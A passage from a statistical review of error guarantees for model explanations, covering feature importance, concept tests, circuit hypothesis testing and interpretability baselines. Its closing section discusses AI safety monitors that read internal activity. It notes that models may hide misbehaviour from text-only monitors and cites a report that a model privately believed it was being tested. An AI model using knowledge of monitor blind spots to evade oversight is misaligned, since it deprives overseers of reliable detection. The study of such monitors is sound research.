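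If a model takes a minute to train, LOCO needs less than two hours of training, the population method more than eight hours, and the conditional randomization test 139 days. Modeling the features can take much less computing than refitting the main model. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* uses a simple model to predict each feature from the others, even when the main model is complicated.

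Interactions take more computing because 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and refitting without each feature and each pair requires fitting 5,051 models. Minipatches avoid these refits. In a simulation with only 20 features, Allen reports that minipatch interaction scores took about 20 seconds, while competing methods took more than 24 hours.

*Lazy training* adjusts a trained neural network instead of training a new one. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) use it in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* after replacing a feature with its mean. They approximate the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. Finding the best small change in the weights is then a logistic regression with a penalty on large changes, which is much easier to solve than the original training problem.

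The method was tested on a network that distinguishes handwritten 8s from 9s. Removing the bottom half of the image raised the error by 0.075 with full retraining, 0.129 with lazy training and 1.050 with the mean filled in and the network left unadjusted. The final lazy fit took about 4.5 seconds, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining, but choosing the penalty took 30 further fits. If each of those took even one second, the whole procedure would be slower than retraining, unless the analyst reused the same penalty for many features.

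In simulations with 5,000 observations and ten features, lazy training took about a quarter as long as the rival package *dnn-inference* on linear data and a fifth as long on nonlinear data. It detected each of the nine relevant features at least 96% of the time and wrongly reported the irrelevant one in 5.9% of linear and 4.7% of nonlinear datasets.

The theory doesn't yet explain this success. It requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of observations. That square root is about 71 here, but the network had more than 3,000 weights. The 2023 benchmark also found that an earlier version of lazy training did not consistently control false findings. Very large datasets are also a problem because the exact calculation needs a matrix with a row and a column for every observation, which would take up about two terabytes for 500,000 people.

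### Records that are not independent

Suppose the hospital has 20 records for each of 500 patients, and the signs of any two error differences for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The 10,000 records then contain about as much information as

$$\frac{10{,}000}{1+19\times0.5}\approx950$$

independent ones. A sign test that counts all 10,000 separately would report a useless feature about 31% of the time instead of 5%.

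Random sample splitting makes this worse if it divides a patient's records between the training and test halves. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) reports simulations in which data splitting controlled the error rate for independent observations but not for correlated ones, because the two halves were not independent.

The analyst can fix this by keeping each patient's records together and averaging the differences within each patient, as Giesecke and colleagues did for mortgages, and then counting 500 patients in the test. For a feature that everybody shares, such as the market interest rate, the analyst would have to count months instead. The mortgage test data covered only 156 months, and neighbouring months tend to be alike.

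### A population that changes

An interval describes the population that supplied the test cases. In the earlier example, one patient in ten had a mutation, and dropping it from the model raised the average error by 0.091. At a hospital where one patient in 100 has the mutation, the rise would be only 0.0001. However much data the first hospital collected, nobody could detect this difference without comparing the two hospitals' patients.

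If only the mix of patients differs, the analyst can reweight the test cases. For a hospital where half the patients have the mutation, each carrier counts five times and each other patient about 0.56 times. The estimate then relies heavily on a few carriers, so 1,000 test patients give only about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones. The method also assumes that the mutation affects the model's errors in the same way at both hospitals. If a new treatment has changed the outcomes for carriers, the analyst needs new patients with known outcomes. Detecting a feature that helps in 55% of cases would again take about 620 new patients.

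### Choosing after looking

Suppose 100 features are useless and the analyst reports a 90% interval only for the one with the highest score. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, this interval contains zero only if none of the 100 scores is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, which has probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of this problem, found in simulations that ordinary intervals fell well short of 90% coverage when the real effects were absent or moderate. Coverage was close to 90% when the effects were strong, probably because the same parameters were then selected nearly every time.

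The simplest fix is to make all 100 intervals hold at once. The guarantee then applies however the analyst chose the feature. A Bonferroni correction does this but doubles the width, from 1.645 to 3.29 standard errors each way. Choosing features on one half of the data and testing them on the other avoids the extra width but leaves fewer cases for each step. For lower limits, a third option is to report zero for every unselected group of SNPs, as Zhang and Janson did for platelet counts.

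*Selective inference* uses the same data for both steps and compares the chosen feature's score with its distribution among datasets that would have led to the same choice. This normally requires a separate derivation for each selection algorithm. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* automates the derivation for a broad class of algorithms. In its simulations, the method controlled false findings even for correlated observations and had more power than a Bonferroni correction. However, the analyst has to choose features with an algorithm the method covers, not by looking at plots.

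Reusing a test set is the same mistake made more slowly. The hospital might try up to 20 versions of its model and stop when a gene becomes significant. If the tests were independent, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, a useless gene would appear significant at least once 64% of the time. Using the same patients makes the results more alike, which usually lowers this figure, but not to 5%.

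The safest solution is to set aside a final test set that nobody uses until the analysis is fixed. If that isn't possible, the hospital can limit what it learns from the test set. Suppose it asks ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a new version predicts better than the old one, and bases its decisions on nothing else in the test data. Ten answers can lead to at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ final analyses, so the hospital divides its 5% error rate by 1,024. With 1,000 patients, the half-width of Hoeffding's interval for one feature rises from 0.086 to 0.146.

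### Giving up arbitrary models

An analyst can avoid some of these data and computing requirements by choosing a model whose structure makes intervals easier to derive. An *explainable boosting machine* learns a separate curve for each feature from many small decision trees and adds the curves together. The analyst can plot each curve, but usually has to retrain the model on hundreds of bootstrap samples to put an error band around it, and this method has little theoretical support. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) derive the band directly.

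The method changes the training so that the model averages its trees instead of adding them up. After many rounds, each curve approaches a weighted sum of the outcomes in the training data. Such sums are approximately normal in large samples, and the weights give the standard error. The software groups each feature's values into at most a few hundred bins, so after training, the time to compute an interval doesn't grow with the number of observations.

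Fang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 observations and 5 to 20 features. Its 95% intervals covered the truth about 95% of the time, compared with 29–51% for the bootstrap, but were five to seven times as wide. They took 3 to 12 seconds to compute, compared with 21 to 43 for the bootstrap. The original machine predicted more accurately than the new version, with a typical error of 0.58 compared with 1.00 for 20 features.

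The biggest gain is that the method needs less data. The typical error of the fitted curves shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ for any fixed number of features, so halving it takes eight times as much data. For an arbitrary function of 20 features, assuming only that it doesn't change too steeply, the best guaranteed rate is $n^{-1/22}$, so halving the error takes about four million times as much data.

This speed depends on the assumption that the true relationship is a sum of separate curves. In AICO's simulation, features 4 and 5 affected the outcome only through their product. The best additive model gives both features flat curves, and more data would narrow the bands around those curves. Fang and colleagues say that isolated interactions are easy to add, but the analyst has to know which ones to include. On three real datasets with interactions, their method predicted better than a linear model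 but worse than random forests and ordinary boosting.

The theory also requires independent noise of constant variance, no steep jumps in the curves, and trees whose splits don't depend on the outcomes used to fill in their predictions. Correlated features are also a problem. The version that Fang and colleagues recommend for realistic data requires the smoothing patterns of any two features to overlap by less than $1/(p-1)$ on a scale from 0 to 1, where $p$ is the number of features (about 5% for 20 features). They checked this condition on data and found it plausible, but two nearly identical blood tests would violate it.

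## Can explanations of large language models carry such guarantees?

A guarantee that treats the trained model as a fixed function applies equally to models of any size. Suppose the hospital uses a large language model to predict from medical records which patients will return within a month. It can delete the medication list from 620 records, run the model again and count how often the prediction gets worse. The sign test is as valid as it is for a small model, provided the records are independent and were not in the model's training data. If the hospital rents the model from a company, it may be unable to check whether the records were in the training data.

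Guarantees for individual words are much harder to get. LOCO would require retraining the model without each feature, which is impractical. It also isn't clear what the features would be, because the 57th words of two records don't correspond to each other. Words depend strongly on their neighbours, so blanking or shuffling them produces text unlike anything in the training data. Plausible replacements have to come from a second language model, as they did when Burns and colleagues tested film reviews, and that model's errors can be mistaken for findings about the first.

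Long records are harder to explain. A long record may mention a diagnosis a dozen times, so replacing one mention doesn't change the model's output. A 2,000-word record also needs 2,000 tests, one for each word. With 100 redraws per word and a target FDR of 20%, the Interpretability Randomization Test would require 200,001 model runs and could report either no words or at least 100.

### Testing concepts instead of words

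An analyst can avoid some of these problems by testing a few concepts that people understand. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) does this for image classifiers. The classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and calculates its output from the embedding. A concept such as "stripes" has its own list of numbers, and comparing the two lists gives a score for how much of the concept the image contains. The user chooses the concepts, typically about 20, and learning how their scores vary together is far easier than learning the distribution of 100,000 pixels.

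Teneggi and Sulam test three null hypotheses. The *global* one is that the output is independent of the concept's score across all images. The *global conditional* one is that the concept adds no information about the output once the other concepts are known. For example, "stick" may be associated with the output "dog" but add no information once "tail" and "paws" are known. The *local* one is the null hypothesis of SHAP-XRT, applied to the concepts in a particular image instead of its pixels.

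Unlike the pixels, 20 concept scores don't determine the output exactly, so a null hypothesis of conditional independence can be true. But the test's result depends on which concepts the user lists. For example, "stick" might become significant if the user left out "tail" and "paws".

### How a bettor's wealth becomes evidence

The tests work like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) describes the principle. Anyone who claims to know the probabilities should be willing to sell any payoff for its expected value, so a sceptic who gets rich by buying such payoffs has evidence against the claim. The bettor starts with wealth $K_0=1$, and after round $t$ has

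$$K_t=K_{t-1}(1+v_t\kappa_t).$$

Here $v_t$ is the fraction of wealth the bettor stakes, and the payoff $\kappa_t$ lies between −1 and 1. The bettor must choose $v_t$ before seeing the payoff.

If the null hypothesis is true, the payoffs average zero and no strategy can raise the expected wealth above 1. Suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching 20. Wealth never falls below zero, so if the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, the expected wealth would be more than $0.05\times20=1$, which is impossible. So the chance of *ever* reaching 20 is at most 5%. The analyst can look at the result after every image and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which wouldn't be valid with an ordinary p-value.

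Each round of the global test uses two images. The analyst swaps their concept scores, so that each output is paired with the other image's score. If the output and the concept are independent, the swapped pairs are as likely as the real ones. The analyst uses earlier rounds to learn a formula that tends to give real pairs higher values than swapped pairs, and the payoff depends on the difference between the two values. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses the same kind of game to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

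The bettor's wealth grows faster when the dependence is stronger. Suppose each payoff is 1 or −1. If the bettor wins 60% of rounds and stakes 20% of the wealth each time, the wealth takes about 150 rounds to reach 20. If the bettor wins 80% of rounds and stakes 60%, it takes about 16. Teneggi and Sulam therefore rank concepts by how quickly their tests reject the null hypothesis. The 5% error rate applies to each rejection but not to the ranking. A concept with a strong but complicated effect may also take long to detect.

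Testing 20 concepts requires a correction for multiple testing. To control the FDR at 5%, the first concept must reach a wealth of $20/0.05=400$, the second 200, the third 133 and so on. Unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, this rule controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests.

The global test is distribution-free and valid at any sample size if the images are independent. It needs only an output and a concept score for each case, so it should work equally well for a language model's outputs on independent documents. The two conditional tests assume that one can sample from the distribution of the concepts or embeddings, a form of the model-X assumption. On real images, Teneggi and Sulam have to estimate these distributions, so the tests control the error rate only approximately.

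### What the concept tests found

Teneggi and Sulam first trained a network to count coloured digits in artificial images, for which they knew the correct answers and could sample from the exact distributions. The number of red threes depended on the orange threes and green fives but not on the blue twos or purple sevens. Over 100 repetitions, the global test kept false findings for the two irrelevant digits within the 5% limit. The conditional test was also valid, but with only 100 images it ranked blue twos above green fives. A version that could detect only linear relationships found almost nothing.

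The local test correctly found that green fives mattered only in images that also contained orange threes. A popular heat-map method, Grad-CAM, highlighted only the red threes in these images, so a user would not have learned that the green fives mattered.

The results on animal photographs are less impressive. Using eight models, the team tested 20 concepts for each of ten species, ten that annotators had marked as present and ten marked as absent. They compared each method's top ten concepts with the annotations. The F1 score was 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for a linear method without error control. Picking ten of the 20 concepts at random would score 0.50 on average. However, the annotations describe the animals rather than what the models use. A model may well use the absence of stripes to recognize a horse, and it would be correct for the tests to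 report it.

### Testing a circuit

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can ask which parts produce a behaviour. In *mechanistic interpretability*, they often look for a *circuit*, a small set of the model's connections that is supposed to carry out a task. A network with 1,000 connections has about $10^{301}$ possible circuits, so some will probably fit the data by luck.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests six published circuits. One is for completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. To run the circuit alone, the researchers replace the values arriving through the other connections with values from a similar prompt, such as one with the year 1901. This keeps the sentence's structure but removes the need for a number above 73.

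Three strict tests check whether the circuit is perfect. The *equivalence* test rejects the circuit if either the circuit or the whole model outperforms the other significantly more than 60% of the time. The *independence* test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is still related to the whole model's. Both tests are valid for any distribution of prompts if the prompts are independent. The *minimality* test assumes that randomly added connections are unnecessary, and looks for connections in the circuit that matter no more than those.

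Two circuits that engineers built by hand into small models passed all three tests. Of the four circuits that researchers discovered in trained models, one for continuing repeated text passed two tests and one for completing code documentation passed one. The other two, both in an early language model called GPT-2 small, passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the year circuit without making it less faithful to the model.

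A circuit passes these tests unless they detect a flaw, so the 5% error rate limits only how often a perfect circuit fails. A bad circuit can still pass often. If the whole model does better than the circuit on 75% of prompts, a binomial version of the equivalence test with only 20 prompts would still pass the circuit about 77% of the time. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass.

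A circuit passes their *sufficiency* test only if there is strong evidence that it is more faithful to the model than 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits, it has to be more faithful than at least 96. The test's error rate is exact because the analyst generates the random circuits, but how hard the test is to pass depends on the size of those circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, while the other two beat only random circuits containing up to about 30%. The discovered circuits are therefore imperfect but much better than chance.

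### How much do circuits change?

Shi's tests apply to a fixed circuit, but a different set of prompts might have produced a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuit varies for three language tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion weights. They resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. The circuits were less stable in the larger models.

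The instability begins with the individual connections. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. When the effect was estimated with a common fast approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but small errors can still put a connection near the cutoff on the wrong side of it.

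The choice of method can matter even more. For one task in a Llama model, two variants of the same search produced circuits of six and nine connections, only one of which appeared in both.

These resampling checks don't provide guarantees, because no theorem connects an overlap of 0.56 to the chance that a connection belongs in the circuit. Circuits may also differ less between researchers than this figure suggests, since the overlap was 0.79 when Méloux and colleagues drew new prompts from the same kind of source. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

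Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a proved guarantee of stability. They run any circuit-finding algorithm many times, each time deleting each example with probability $p$. A connection counts as certified if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits. If somebody changes $r$ examples, a run is unaffected whenever it happens to delete all of them, which has probability $p^r$. The connection's share can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$, and it stays above one half if

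$$r\le\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}.$$

With $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.9$, this allows five changed examples. The connection might no longer be certified after these changes, but most runs would still include it. The share is an estimate from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

This guarantee assumes nothing about the distribution of the data, but it covers only small changes, whereas two researchers who each collect 100 prompts will usually have none in common. On language tasks with GPT-2 small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

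Stability also doesn't show that a circuit is the only correct explanation. In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two parts of a network, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output, and so does a circuit with only B. An algorithm that always picks A would be perfectly stable, but it would miss that B also copies the input. Testing more inputs can't distinguish the two circuits, but an experiment that forces A to be 1 can, because the output is then always 1, which the circuit with only B can't explain. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments are needed.

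### Comparing a model with random ones

An interpretability method may also find structure that has nothing to do with what the model learned. *Dead Salmons* proposes running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. The p-value comes from the rank of the real network's result among the random ones, as in the Interpretability Randomization Test. Testing 12 layers at the 5% level with a Bonferroni correction requires at least 239 copies, because fewer can't give a small enough p-value.

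The researchers applied the test to *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. They used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and the language model BERT. In every layer, a probe could tell favourable from unfavourable reviews far better than chance, but it never did significantly better than probes on 100 random networks. A random network scrambles words without erasing them, so a probe can still pick up on words such as "excellent". The result doesn't prove that training added nothing, and the advantage over random networks grew in later layers.

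A similar comparison shows that much of a language model's apparent map of the world was already in the vectors that represent words before any processing. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and they still explained 38% after passing through layers with random weights. By the end of the network, the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

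Rejecting this null hypothesis shows only that the finding is unlikely to come from a random network. This is a weak test for a trained model, so *Dead Salmons* also recommends other comparisons, such as randomizing a single block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model.

### Can text descriptions of a model's activity have error rates?

The demand for error rates is growing because AI companies have started to rely on such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that can improve safety soon. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss misbehaviour. Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to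 be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes a pattern of internal activity in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. In principle, the two models could come to use a phrase with a meaning other than its ordinary one. Both start as copies of the model being explained, which presumably keeps their language close to ordinary usage.

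False alarms are easy to limit in a monitor built on these descriptions. Suppose the monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score, and the company has scores for 999 harmless conversations. If the monitor raises an alarm only when a new score exceeds the tenth highest of these, a new harmless conversation from the same population has at most a 1% chance of triggering an alarm. The proof uses only ranks, as in conformal prediction. But a million conversations could still produce 10,000 false alarms, a heavy burden if only ten conversations were dangerous.

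Missed cases are harder to limit because the company needs real examples of the misbehaviour. As with anchors, 59 successes in 59 independent cases would give 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of cases like them. But real cases are rare, and models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave may not resemble the ones that misbehave later.

Measuring how often the descriptions are wrong requires knowing the truth. When a description names a user's occupation, researchers can compare it with the facts. If 170 of 200 such descriptions were correct, the usual 95% interval for the tool's accuracy would run from 80% to 90%. Researchers have no comparable way to check whether a model believes it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions indicated this belief more than 5% of the time in ten of 16 evaluations of Claude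 Opus 4.6, although the model rarely mentioned it. If the tool wrongly reported the belief one time in 20, a rate of 5% could consist entirely of errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, which makes the descriptions more credible but doesn't establish their error rate.
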